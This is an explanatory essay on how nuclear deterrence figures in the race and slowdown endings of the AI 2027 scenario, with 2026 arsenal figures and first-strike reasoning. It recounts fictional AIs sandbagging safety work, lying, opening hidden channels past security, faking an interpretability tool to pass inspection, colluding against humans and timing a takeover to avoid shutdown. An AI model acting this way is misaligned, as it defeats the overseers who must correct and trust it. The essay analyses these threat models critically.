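# Nuclear deterrence in the two endings of AI 2027

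## What is AI 2027, and what must a reader know about nuclear deterrence?

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario of how artificial intelligence might develop and how the United States and China might respond. Its authors are Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI; Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy; Romeo Dean, then a student at Harvard; and Scott Alexander, a blogger who rewrote the group's material as a story. Their organisation, the nonprofit AI Futures Project, published it on 3 April 2025. In the story, the two countries race toward superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the leading US company keeps using an AI it has reason to distrust, and AIs with their own goals end up in control on both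 sides. In the "slowdown" ending, the company shuts that AI down and builds a trustworthy one, and the two governments sign a treaty in 2028.

Both governments have nuclear weapons throughout. Neither ending contains a nuclear war, so each depends on an assumption, often unstated, about why deterrence held or stopped mattering.

*AI 2027* draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of governments and companies, and on comments from over 100 people. Its authors wrote the story forward, one period at a time, until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They say they are aiming for predictive accuracy and recommending neither ending, though they think slowing down is the better of the two choices. They wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them. They then wrote the slowdown ending by asking what would most likely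 leave humans in control if the story started from the same branching point. The slowdown ending is therefore a conditional forecast, and a reader can find its 2028 treaty unlikely without disagreeing with them. They made their actual proposal later. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July 2026 that the group wants to delay superintelligence to 2040 by slowing research, forcing more openness from AI companies and spreading power across more companies and countries.

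Their confidence also drops as the story goes on. They consider the part up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the rest, and they think the leap in AI ability during 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster. When they published, 2027 was their single most likely year for human-level AI, though their median estimates were somewhat later. They write that by October 2027 in the story, they are guessing at the strategy of AIs more capable than the best humans, which they compare to predicting the chess moves of a much better player. The arms buildup and the treaty both come after that point.

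### The story up to the vote

The story's leading US company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, are both fictional. OpenBrain uses its AIs to do AI research, so each model speeds up work on the next. China starts with about 12% of the world's AI computing power. In mid-2026 its leaders begin to nationalise AI research and gather their chips in a secure zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2, then OpenBrain's best model. The US President retaliates with cyberattacks, which do little immediate damage to the hardened Chinese site. Both countries also reposition military forces around Taiwan.

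In March OpenBrain has an AI that outperforms the best human programmers, and by June the company is making about a year of algorithmic progress every month. In September it has Agent-4, which runs as 300,000 copies at roughly 50 times human thinking speed, each better at AI research than any person. Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones OpenBrain meant to give it. OpenBrain's safety researchers suspect this, partly because adding random noise to the model improves its work on some safety tasks, which suggests it was doing them badly on purpose. They have no proof, and DeepCent is only two months behind.

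In *AI 2027*, a whistleblower gives the safety team's memo to the *New York Times* in October. Amid the uproar, the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company and government representatives, which must decide whether OpenBrain may keep using Agent-4. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. In the slowdown ending, it votes 6–4 "to slow down and reassess", a result that requires only two members to switch sides.

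### Nuclear weapons before the split

Nuclear deterrence enters the shared story in August 2027, when US defence officials, having watched AIs take over AI research, start to take seriously what had been hypothetical a year earlier. They ask whether AI might undermine nuclear deterrence, and whether a six-month lead in AI, used for cyberwarfare, could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless". The President wonders whether it is safe to put AIs into military command-and-control networks, the systems that carry orders and information between leaders and forces, and OpenBrain reassures him. In this part of the story, nobody answers the questions about deterrence, and AI 2027 offers no mechanism by which AI would defeat a nuclear arsenal, apart from the remark on cyberwarfare.

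US officials plan for threats to the American lead. The government could seize other US companies' datacenters and hand them to OpenBrain. The White House also asks the Pentagon to plan, as a last resort, "kinetic" attacks on Chinese datacenters, meaning attacks with physical weapons rather than code. AI 2027 does not list the targets. But by August more than half of China's AI computing power is at Tianwan, which the scenario describes as the largest nuclear power plant in the world, so any serious plan would have to deal with a target next to working reactors.

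Diplomats consider what an AI arms control treaty might look like and ask whether America and China could avoid nuclear war if AI progress threatened to overturn deterrence. They see some grounds for hope, since large datacenters are hard to hide and earlier nuclear treaties could serve as a starting point. The US government still prefers to lengthen its lead. China has 10% of the world's computing power and US companies together have 70%, so China has more to gain from a deal, but its overtures to US diplomats lead nowhere. Chinese hawks want action against Taiwan, whose chipmaker TSMC supplies more than 80% of America's AI chips.

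In October, those who want to keep using Agent-4 raise the same options again. They argue that a slowdown would give away the lead unless the government can sabotage the Chinese project, probably with kinetic strikes, or negotiate a last-minute treaty. They consider both extreme and unlikely. By the time the committee votes, US officials have raised the possibility that AI breaks nuclear deterrence, asked for a plan to attack the territory of China, a nuclear power, and turned away China's approaches about arms control. How dangerous this is depends on how deterrence works.

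### How deterrence works

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by making sure that the attacker would suffer unbearable destruction in return. The defender doesn't have to be able to stop the attack, but it must have enough weapons left afterwards to retaliate. Ten missiles that an enemy can't find may therefore deter it more than a thousand that it could destroy in one raid. The opening nuclear attack is called a first strike, and nuclear retaliation by the country attacked is called a second strike. Survivability is the ability of nuclear forces to remain usable after an enemy attack.

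Counterforce is attack aimed at the enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities. It is meant to reduce the enemy's retaliation, so anything that helps find, hit or disable launchers supports it. Missile defences also help, because they can intercept the few missiles that survive the attack and are launched. This is why other nuclear powers can see a defensive system as a threat. In *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) attribute part of Russia's modernisation to its leaders' long-held belief that US missile defence endangers their ability to retaliate.

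A disarming strike has to work almost perfectly. Suppose a country has 100 launchers, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, so at least one launcher survives nearly two times in three. If the chance per launcher is 95%, the chance of destroying them all falls to about 0.6%. The weak point in this calculation is the assumption of independence, because a single event can affect many launchers. A cyberattack that disabled the whole launch system would stop every missile at once, and a warning that reached the defender ten minutes early might save most of them.

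Leaders who fear such a strike have reasons to fire early. Let D be the damage a country expects if its enemy strikes first, R the damage it expects from the enemy's surviving weapons if it strikes first itself, and q the probability that the enemy is going to strike. The expected damage is q × D from waiting and R from striking first, so striking first looks less damaging once q is greater than R/D. If both arsenals can survive an attack, R is about as large as D, and even near-certainty that war is coming gives no reason to go first. If a first strike would cut R to a tenth of D, any q above 10% is enough. The enemy can make the same calculation, which raises q for both countries. Real leaders do not decide by formula, and many would refuse to start a nuclear war at any value of q, but the pressure to strike first grows as q rises or R falls.

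Missiles with several warheads, each aimed at its own target, make that pressure worse. Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles in silos whose positions are known, and destroying a silo takes two warheads. An attacker with one warhead per missile would need 200 missiles to destroy all the other side's silos, twice as many as it has. If every missile carries ten warheads, 20 missiles are enough to destroy all 100 silos and the 1,000 warheads in them. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, warns that leaders facing such weapons may come under pressure in a crisis to launch before they lose their own.

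One response is launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report incoming missiles, before they land. Missiles in silos then don't have to survive the attack, because they launch before it arrives. But leaders must decide within minutes, based on data from satellites and radars. The United States and Russia therefore require two independent kinds of sensor to detect an attack before they treat it as real. A cyberattack that blinded or fooled those sensors would undermine launch on warning. The August worry in AI 2027 about a "blind" opponent therefore has a nuclear meaning that the scenario does not spell out.

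Another response is to hide some of the weapons. Missile submarines, which carry long-range nuclear missiles, are usually the hardest part of an arsenal to find, and a country with some of them safely at sea can wait out an alarm. But as Kristensen and Korda point out, modern missiles fired from submarines close to an enemy's coast arrive much faster than land-based ones, which leaves that enemy less time to think.

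Strategists also distinguish between pre-emptive and preventive strikes. A state strikes pre-emptively when it believes it is about to be attacked. The usual example is Israel's raid on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, when Egyptian troops were massed near the border. A state strikes preventively when nobody is about to attack it but it expects to be much weaker later, as Israel did when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Secure submarines remove much of the motive for pre-emption, but they help less against prevention if the attacker believes the submarines will soon be easy to find. The Pentagon's datacenter plan in *AI 2027* is preventive, and so is much of what the Chinese hawks want.

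Threats to nuclear forces do not always lead to nuclear use. In May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases with conventional weapons. Kristensen and Korda say these bases probably have nuclear roles, yet both governments took deliberate steps to keep the fighting conventional. This is only one case, and India was not trying to disarm Pakistan, but it is evidence that bombing near a nuclear base does not automatically set off a launch.

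### The arsenals in 2026

Kristensen and Korda estimate that nine countries held 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. The United States and Russia held about 83% of the warheads available for use. The table gives their estimates for the three largest arsenals. "Stockpile" excludes retired warheads, and "deployed" warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational forces.

| January 2026 | United States | Russia | China |
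|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads in stockpile | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |
| Deployed warheads | 1,770 | 1,796 | about 34, very uncertain |
| Launchers for intercontinental land-based missiles | 400 | 324 | about 475 |
| Missile submarines | 14 | 13 | 6 |
| Missiles the submarines can carry | 280 | 208 | 72 |
| Warheads assigned to submarines | 1,895 | 928 | 72 |
| Of these, deployed | about 970 | about 704 | part of the 34, if any |

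Two of the 14 American submarines are probably in long-term maintenance at any time, and one or two of the other 12 are usually undergoing shorter work. That leaves ten or eleven available for patrols in the Atlantic and the Pacific, though not all are at sea at once. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* lists two home bases, in Washington State and Georgia, so submarines in port are easy to locate. Each submarine carries 20 missiles, each with an average of four or five warheads, so one surviving submarine could deliver 80 to 100 warheads.

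Russia usually has about two of its missile submarines in refit. The rest carry some 64 warheads each, if the deployed total is spread evenly over them. According to Kristensen and colleagues, Russia keeps its silo and submarine missiles ready to launch within minutes. Its official policy, revised in 2024, allows it to use nuclear weapons if it has reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way, which amounts to launch on warning. The policy also covers attacks on critical infrastructure that would disrupt a nuclear response, and a massed launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones across the border. An enemy could meet either of these conditions without using a nuclear weapon. It is unclear whether the Russian military has changed its plans to match. Russia has seven times as many warheads as China but plays a small part in *AI 2027*. It tries and fails to steal Agent-2, spreads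 propaganda, and joins European leaders in demanding a pause.

New START, the treaty that capped deployed US and Russian long-range warheads and had the two countries exchange data on them, expired in February 2026. China was never a party to it. Russia has indicated that it will stay within the old limits for now, but the United States rejected an offer to do so jointly. The diplomats in AI 2027 hope to build on past nuclear treaties, and that foundation has weakened since the scenario was published in April 2025.

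China's forces are the most exposed of the three and are changing fastest. China stores the great majority of its warheads separately from the missiles that would carry them. Its six submarines hold 12 missiles each, and Kristensen and Korda estimate that each missile has one warhead. The US Defense Department assesses that the fleet now conducts "near-continuous" patrols, and US officials have said privately that a submarine on patrol may be carrying nuclear warheads. If only one submarine is on patrol, China would have about a dozen warheads at sea for a second strike. The Defense Department also assesses that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields by 2025, but there is no public evidence that those missiles carry warheads.

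China has long promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, a policy known as no first use, and it reaffirmed the promise in a white paper in November 2025. If it keeps this promise, China would not answer a conventional attack on its datacenters with a nuclear one. But an adversary cannot verify the promise, and China's forces are moving toward a posture that makes it harder to keep. The Defense Department believes that China is preparing to be able to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, using satellites that can reportedly detect an incoming missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. China could still say that the other side went first if the warning was real, but a false warning could lead it to start a nuclear war without intending to break its promise.

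## How does the race ending's arms buildup bear on nuclear forces?

After the Oversight Committee votes to keep using Agent-4, Agent-4 continues designing its successor, Agent-5. OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 inside the company in November 2027, and 400,000 copies of it work together almost as a single mind. Agent-4 has given Agent-5 the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4 by gathering power and resources and getting rid of threats, but OpenBrain believes that Agent-5 follows the company's rules. Over the next two years, Agent-5 helps start and then end an arms race with China.

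### Washington turns down a pause

Agent-5 first needs permission to do more, so it shows the committee what it could achieve with greater freedom, including weapons research with the military, untraceable cyberattacks on China, and victory in the arms race. The committee is jubilant and agrees. Untraceable attacks complicate deterrence, because a threat to retaliate works only if the victim knows whom to punish. But with only two leading AI powers, China could probably guess who had attacked it.

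DeepCent is now three months behind. China's leader, the General Secretary, understands that sufficiently advanced AI could let the United States easily bring about regime change in China. Chinese researchers have also frightened him with evidence that the AIs may be misaligned. He offers "unprecedented concessions" in exchange for a treaty to pause AI development, and most of the American public wants to negotiate. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why anyone would stop while winning. He nods, and the race continues. *AI 2027* does not say what the concessions are, so they may or may not include nuclear forces.

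Regime change is a strange thing for a nuclear power to fear. In an interview about AI and deterrence by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, one guest points out that states have long struggled to impose their political will on nuclear-armed rivals, because those rivals might retaliate. The General Secretary might fear that AI will disarm or blind China's forces, or he might fear methods that nuclear weapons can't counter, such as persuasion, bribery and hacking, which would require no new American weapons. Either reading fits the story. He doesn't threaten to use his arsenal while it still works. In the slowdown ending, by contrast, Chinese leaders consider going to war at about this time, even though DeepCent has caught up with OpenBrain by then.

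A review of *AI 2027* in *Inference Magazine* argues that real leaders would not behave as they do in the scenario. The reviewer writes that great powers try to preserve a strategic balance, and that the prospect of deterrence failing would scare both governments, including the one in the lead. A country can be in danger merely because others think it is close to a decisive advantage.

The scenario's own research partly supports the reviewer. Daniel Kokotajlo, its lead author, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that in probably most of the war games his team ran, players strongly wanted some sort of deal. They feared that without one, the other side would build weapons that could win wars and perhaps "even dismantle nuclear deterrence". Distrust held them back, because either country could run self-improving AIs in a hidden datacenter. The President in the race ending instead refuses because he is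 ahead. So the games make it believable that talks would fail, but they are weaker evidence that a president would turn China away so casually.

In July 2026, Kokotajlo offered newer evidence on how far a president would defer to an AI company. He said in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the leading AI company had not captured the Trump administration as OpenBrain captures the White House in the story, and that officials had been more willing to restrain the companies than he had expected. He added that this could still change.

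### Why Agent-5 does not seize power openly

In December 2027 Agent-5 advises cabinet officials, military leaders and powerful members of Congress. The copies that handle classified material run on separate, more secure machines, but Agent-5 has built in hidden ways for them to pass important secrets to the other copies. Amid so much disruption, it could plausibly launch an open coup, but it decides against this because people could probably still "pull the plug".

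According to a footnote, Agent-5 cares much more about reliability than speed, because starting to colonise space a few years later would reduce what it could eventually reach by only a tiny fraction. But a risky move might let humans stop it for good or delay it for a long time, since they still have the advantage in physical capabilities and in "things like access to nuclear weapons".

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a coup today would succeed 90% of the time, and waiting three years would raise the odds to 99% but forfeit one thousandth of everything Agent-5 hopes to gain. Acting now is then worth 0.90 of what it hopes to gain, and waiting is worth 0.99 × 0.999, or about 0.989. Waiting would still be better if it raised the odds by only one percentage point. Even a small chance that human nuclear weapons would destroy Agent-5 is therefore enough to rule out an open coup.

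This is a kind of deterrence between humans and an AI, and it is the only point in the race ending where existing nuclear weapons visibly change what anyone does. But the footnote mentions them only as an example and does not explain how people would use them. Agent-5 runs mostly in American datacenters, so American leaders would have to bomb their own territory, and they would surely try cutting the power first. A foreign government that launched the strike would start a nuclear war with the United States.

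The threat also covers only an open coup. Agent-5 gains power by giving good advice and trading favours, so no one would recognise any of its moves as an attack. In the story, December 2027 is probably the last month in which humans have a plausible chance of controlling their own future. They therefore lose control before the weapons of 2028 and 2029 exist, and presumably while every nuclear silo and submarine still works.

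Kokotajlo and his co-authors say that this part of the plot doesn't need superhuman persuasion, and that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. A lobbyist's skill could more plausibly sway a committee that already wants to continue than persuade generals to give up decisions that armed forces normally guard closely.

### Two AIs give the same warning

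China's AI, DeepCent-2, is mildly superhuman by early 2028. It is suspicious of Agent-5 and recognises that Agent-5 is doing what DeepCent-2 would do given the chance. Both AIs are misaligned but want somewhat different things, so they are not natural allies. They still agree to support each other's interests against the humans. AI 2027 does not describe how they negotiate in secret.

Agent-5 then convinces the US military that China is using DeepCent's models to build terrifying weapons. The threats it lists are drones, robots, advanced hypersonic missiles (very fast missiles that can manoeuvre), interceptors, and an "AI-assisted nuclear first strike". It promises weapons that could resist whatever China can produce within a few months. The top officers put aside their discomfort about letting machines act without a person approving each decision, and they speed up Agent-5's deployment in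 the armed forces and the arms industry. In Beijing, the Chinese AIs are making the same argument.

AI 2027 never reveals whether Agent-5's report was true when it was made. Both countries have alarming new weapons by 2029, but each has been reacting to similar warnings for months, so the buildup doesn't show that the original warning was honest. The first strike is the vaguest item on the list. AI might find launchers, cut the links between leaders and their forces, or plan the timing of an attack, and each of these would call for a very different defence.

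If US leaders believe the report, they will think a Chinese strike more likely, which is one of the conditions that make striking first look attractive. They would normally check such a claim against other evidence. But *AI 2027* suggests intelligence analysis as a military use for Agent-5, work that now occupies close to a million people in the United States. Agent-5 would then be interpreting the evidence that officials might use to check its own warning. Early-warning systems have a similar weakness, because the two kinds of sensor that must confirm an attack would no longer be independent if one untrustworthy AI interpreted the data from both. The story leaves open whether Agent-5 is in charge of those sensors.

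The two AIs have reason to want an arms race but little reason to want a nuclear war, which would destroy the datacenters they run on and the factories they hope to control. The warnings lead both governments to set up special economic zones, where AIs direct the building of factories and the usual rules do not apply. Most of the new capacity goes to building still more capacity, and the rest goes to weapons and consumer goods. By the end of 2028, the zones are producing a million robots a month. The AIs therefore need their governments frightened enough to hand over factories and weapons, but not so frightened that they use their nuclear weapons. Both arsenals remain in or near the hands of anxious people throughout, and AI 2027 doesn't explain how the AIs keep that fear within those limits.

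### The weapons

*AI 2027* mentions its best-known anti-nuclear weapon, the submarine-hunting drone, only in a footnote to Agent-5's promise, and describes the footnote's list of ideas as "very incomplete". The main text for 2029 describes different weapons, which the two countries have built. In the table, the effects marked "possible" are inferences that the scenario does not state.

| Weapon or system | Status in the story | Bearing on nuclear forces |
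|---|---|---|
| Undersea drones that find and follow nuclear submarines | Idea in a footnote | Meant to prevent a second strike |
| Small attack drones that spies smuggle into the country | Idea in a footnote | Possible: submarines in port, bombers on the ground |
| Agent-5 as intelligence analyst | Idea in a footnote | Possible: finding mobile launchers |
| Agent-5 for command and control | Idea in a footnote, though the military does deploy Agent-5 | Possible: planning or resisting a first strike |
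| Agent-5 as spy and hacker | Idea in a footnote | Possible: access to launch systems |
| Hypersonic missiles, AI-assisted first strike | Agent-5's report about China | A threat to China's enemies, if real |
| New interceptors against intercontinental missiles | Built by 2029 | Possible: weaker retaliation |
| New intercontinental missiles that are harder to intercept | Built by 2029 | Possible: stronger retaliation |
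| Insect-sized drones that poison infantry, and bird-sized drones that hunt them | Built by 2029 | None obvious |

The undersea drones are the only weapon on the list with a stated purpose of defeating retaliation. They would find enemy submarines without human help and follow them. On command, they would all attack at once, because a submarine that survived, or that heard of the attack a few minutes early, could still launch its missiles. According to the footnote, the attacker might need "a few thousand" drones. China has six missile submarines, so 3,000 drones would be 500 for each, which suggests that most of them would be searching the ocean rather than following a submarine.

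Such drones would threaten the US arsenal more than China's, because about half of the US stockpile is assigned to submarines, compared with about 12% of China's. If American drones sank every Chinese missile submarine, China would still have its land-based missiles. If Chinese drones sank every American one, the United States would lose the part of its arsenal that is hardest to find. The footnote lists what Agent-5 might build for the United States, but the Chinese AIs are making the same case in Beijing, and nothing in the story prevents them from proposing such drones too.

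The smuggled drones would be like the small explosive drones that pilots now steer by video link, but they would need no signal, so jamming would not stop them. A handful of spies could bring in large numbers and launch them in swarms at datacenters and military bases from a few kilometres away. There would be little warning because the drones would start from inside the country. They probably could not damage a missile in a hardened silo.

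The remaining ideas in the footnote are jobs for Agent-5 rather than weapons. One is command and control, where Agent-5 qualifies because it has been by far the best strategist the US has in every war game and simulation. Advising generals is very different from having the authority to launch nuclear weapons, and it is unclear how far the officers go when they take humans out of the loop.

Of the weapons the two countries build, the interceptors and the new missiles matter most for deterrence. Interceptors make it harder for a country to retaliate after a first strike, and new missiles that can get past them make it easier. Suppose a country has 100 missiles and a first strike destroys 90. If interceptors stop nine of the ten survivors, one gets through. If the survivors are new missiles that interceptors stop only half the time, five get through, enough to destroy several cities. These numbers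 are made up, because *AI 2027* gives none. It also doesn't specify which country is ahead in either technology, or whether the interceptors would work against a large attack.

The race ending never shows a weapon defeating a nuclear deterrent. Neither country fires on the other's nuclear forces, and no test or exercise settles whether such an attack would work. The closest case comes in 2030, when drones hunt down sailors on submarines after biological weapons have killed almost everyone else. Experts disagree about whether AI could disarm a nuclear power. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large enough lead in AI might make it possible.

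### Kokotajlo's case for the arms race

Kokotajlo was more direct about nuclear weapons in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), his May conversation with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat. He imagines two countries that both have superintelligence. One keeps it locked up, while the other lets it design factories and weapons and put them to use. After a year or so, he says, the second country would have complete technological dominance. If that country were China, its stealth drones could overwhelm the American air force and army, and it might also undermine American nuclear deterrence. Perhaps "fancy new laser arrays" would shoot the warheads out of the sky, though he says the details are hard to predict.

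He is much surer of the general claim that an army of superintelligences with a year, plenty of money and no red tape would find some way to undermine nuclear deterrence. He argues that only someone with their head in the sand would expect otherwise. His argument rests on the superintelligences' overall ability, and doesn't depend on lasers, which are not among the weapons in the scenario, or on any other particular device. Similarly, someone can reasonably expect to lose to a much stronger chess player without knowing which move will do it. But a disarming strike has to work almost perfectly, and there may be physical limits on how well even a superintelligence can search an ocean or stop a warhead.

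His example also differs from the race ending in that only one country holds back. In the race ending, both countries deploy their AIs as fast as they can, so each has a superintelligence working to protect its own missiles and to defeat the enemy's. A lead of a few months is a much smaller advantage than being the only country in the race. The interview explains well why neither government would want to stop alone, but it gives less reason to think that either could disarm the other in 2029.

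The fear that deterrence might fail is enough to cause the arms race. Douthat suggests that each side would soon worry about a first strike, as in the worst years of the Cold War, and Kokotajlo agrees. He also agrees that leaders would feel pressure to consider using the new weapons as well as building them. In the race ending, fear drives both governments to build, but the ending doesn't show anyone deciding whether to strike.

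### The 2029 deal

By 2029 the buildup seems self-sustaining, and the rest of the world watches in horror. After a long, AI-assisted debate, the United States and China agree to stop the buildup and to use AI peacefully for everyone's benefit. The two superintelligences propose the central term, that a single successor, Consensus-1, should replace them both. Consensus-1's public purpose is to want both countries, and everyone else, to flourish. The two countries' AIs design the new model and its hardware together. Under international monitoring, America ceremoniously replaces all the chips running Agent-5 with chips running Consensus-1, and China does the same with its own AI.

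A note in *AI 2027* argues that such a swap could work without trust. Once people know how to choose a superintelligence's goals, they can make it carry out a treaty. The difficult part is the changeover, when one side might cheat. If one country breaks the deal when the replacement is 30% complete, it has to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that already runs the new AI, along with all of its rival's. If each country started with 100 units of computing power, the cheater would have 70 against 130. Halfway through the swap it would have 50 against 150, so cheating gets harder with every chip replaced. A hidden datacenter is also risky, because the country's own new AIs would be bound to hunt it down.

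This reasoning fails in the race ending because the AIs don't have the goals people meant to give them. The deal is a real compromise, but it is between Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart, which both aim to avoid fighting each other. Consensus-1 inherits the distorted values of both, and after the swap it has no rival. Inspectors could count the chips and confirm that the old models were gone without learning anything about the new one's goals. In 2027, Agent-5 built a fake tool for reading an AI's thoughts, which gave accurate results in every test but falsely reported that Agent-5's own thoughts were harmless. If the inspectors in 2029 rely on a similar tool, their checks can't show whether Consensus-1 is safe.

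The peace of 2029 is therefore poor evidence about nuclear deterrence. The scenario attributes the peace to two AIs that had agreed to cooperate a year earlier, and it would look much the same whether the undersea drones worked perfectly or had never been built. Fear of retaliation may have helped to keep human leaders from attacking in the meantime, but *AI 2027* doesn't present it as a cause of the deal.

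In the story, the deal ends the buildup and replaces the AIs. The story does not mention dismantling existing weapons or include any other nuclear power in the talks, and nuclear warheads do not come up again in the race ending. In the 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo describes Vladimir Putin sitting on a pile of nuclear weapons and worrying that AIs might invent a counter to them "any month now". In the race ending, Russia would have had that worry throughout two years of other countries' rearmament.

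## How does the slowdown ending avoid war, and what does its treaty cover?

The slowdown lasts a few months and takes place inside one company. After the committee votes to reassess, OpenBrain locks the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 communicate. Its researchers question isolated copies, catch them telling contradictory lies, and shut the model down. The replacement, Safer-1, reasons in written English that people can follow, but it speeds up AI research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. DeepCent doesn't slow down, and by December 2027 its AI has roughly caught up with OpenBrain's.

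### China considers war

The United States still has far more chips. In November the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national security, to shut down the AI projects of the five US companies trailing OpenBrain. They sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share. AIs now do all the research in both countries, so brilliant human researchers can no longer make up for a shortage of chips with better algorithms. China's leaders increasingly fear that America will build a lead they can never close.

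China's leaders want both countries to slow down, and they consider going to war if they can't get that. AI 2027 doesn't describe the war, but it says China was already preparing to invade Taiwan. An invasion would threaten America's supply of new chips, but OpenBrain would keep the existing chips that give it its fivefold advantage. To remove that advantage quickly, China would have to attack datacenters in the United States.

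Scott Alexander, one of the co-authors, raises that possibility in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He writes that if Russia had heard that America would have nuclear weapons within a year, it could have surrendered or gambled on destroying the American programme. A country about to reach superintelligence three months late might face the same choice. He thinks that, at best, this moment gives the two countries an opening for a deal, and he leaves readers to judge how likely that is. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that strong norms against using nuclear weapons let a country hope that its neighbour's arsenal will stay unused, but that there is no such norm about superintelligence.

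Alexander's comparison fits China imperfectly. Unlike the Russia in his example, which has no nuclear weapons, China has hundreds, so it can threaten retaliation instead of having to surrender or gamble. China never attacks in the story, and AI 2027 mostly doesn't explain why.

Diplomats discuss five options: doing nothing, going to war, pausing AI development, merging the two countries' research into one international project, and creating an international regulator like the agency that inspects nuclear sites. Engineers in both countries have been working on ways to check compliance, and an appendix to *AI 2027* explains the main ones. The easiest is for inspectors to verify that chips are switched off. Each country would expect the other to hide some chips, but a hidden cluster with 5% of the old computing power could do research only about 5% as fast. Over a longer period, the country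 that was better at hiding chips would gain an advantage. Switching off all the chips would also be extremely expensive.

The other main option is to seal each chip in a box with a device that reports what the chip is doing. Each country would help design the devices and supervise their installation in the other's datacenters. Legal datacenters would keep working under these rules, so small hidden ones would struggle to compete. The story's AIs seem confident that a fairly aggressive version could work.

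Neither government acts on these proposals, because neither wants to look as if it is giving in and neither believes that the devices can guarantee the other's honesty. The United States instead tightens its export controls and requires all chips to carry tamper-resistant controls, including location tracking. In August, US diplomats had been asking how to avoid nuclear war if AI upset deterrence. By December, the discussion is entirely about AI, apart from the option of war itself, and none of the options on the diplomats' list deals directly with nuclear forces.

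### Safer-3's three options

By February 2028 the extra chips are starting to give OpenBrain an advantage. Its newest model, Safer-3, speeds up AI research 200-fold, compared with 150-fold for DeepCent-1. US cyberattacks, and the precautions they force on DeepCent, now slow China's progress by 40%, up from 25% in December. According to a footnote, the best remaining methods of sabotage work from outside DeepCent's secure zone: tampering with chip deliveries, targeting the few people involved, or disrupting power and other supplies. The zone is at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, so American agents may be trying to disrupt electricity at or near working reactors while Chinese leaders are considering war.

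Safer-3 is better than top human experts at nearly every mental task, and OpenBrain has trained it to have the goals the company intended. OpenBrain's chief executive checks most decisions with it, and the President asks it about geopolitics. When they ask it for a way forward, it describes three options.

- The United States could do nothing, which here means keeping its AIs locked up. If China then let its own AIs improve themselves and put them into its armed forces and economy, China would end up with an overwhelming advantage.
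- It could race hard until it was able to crush China militarily or "destroy them from the inside without firing a shot". China might see this coming and start a war to prevent it, possibly a nuclear one. Safer-3 adds that China is already making vague threats to that effect.
- It could make a deal that gives each country most of what it wants and avoids the risk of war. Such a deal might bring AI into the economy more slowly and direct it away from weapons. Safer-3 also thinks that extra time would reduce the risk of people losing control of its successors.

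Safer-3 warns American leaders that their own race could provoke a nuclear war, which gives them a reason to hold back. They also have good grounds to trust its advice. In the race ending, by contrast, Agent-5 makes American officers want more weapons by telling them that China may be preparing a nuclear first strike.

The Chinese threats are harder to interpret. Answering an American lead in AI with a nuclear attack would break China's no-first-use promise. The threats may instead be about conventional war, which could turn nuclear later. AI 2027 calls them vague, and American leaders in the story also have to guess what they mean.

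### The President's bet

After consulting his advisers and the Oversight Committee, the President decides to race. He calls the strategy "We win, they lose", a slogan that AI 2027 traces to the investor Marc Andreessen. He reasons that China may not go to war, and that if it does, "a deal can probably be made before it goes nuclear".

The bet has two parts, and "probably" could cover a wide range of odds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that racing brings a 20% chance of war and that negotiators end four wars in five before anyone uses a nuclear weapon. The chance of nuclear war is then 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If the chance of war is 50% and negotiators succeed only half the time, the chance of nuclear war is 25%. Nothing in the story helps the President tell these two cases apart.

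The second part of the bet has some historical support, since India and Pakistan kept their fighting conventional in May 2025. But neither government thought it was about to lose its independence permanently, which is what Chinese leaders fear in the story. If the United States and China could agree on a deal during a war, they could presumably agree on one beforehand, with far less harm. Waiting makes sense for the President only if he expects to be strong enough later to need no deal, or to get a much better one.

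DeepCent-1 makes similar arguments in Beijing, and both countries announce special economic zones. The slowdown ending therefore has an arms race too. Kokotajlo told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2025 that both endings include a "crazy arms buildup" in 2028. American factories build about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of the factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. OpenBrain starts doing this, and forecasters in the story expect production of all kinds of robots to reach a million a month by the middle of the year. In the race ending, production reaches that figure by the end of the year.

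Alexander said in the same interview that without an arms race, he would expect the AIs to stay in their datacenters until somebody agreed to let them out. In both endings, then, the countries put AI into factories and weapons partly because they fear each other, even though the American AI is honest in the slowdown ending.

Most of the new robots work in factories and on building sites, but the Pentagon gets priority in using them. By May 2028 the zones also produce "drones and missiles of many shapes and sizes". AI 2027 doesn't specify whether any of the missiles carry nuclear warheads or any of the drones can follow submarines. The robot army is still much smaller than human armies, though its technology is far more advanced.

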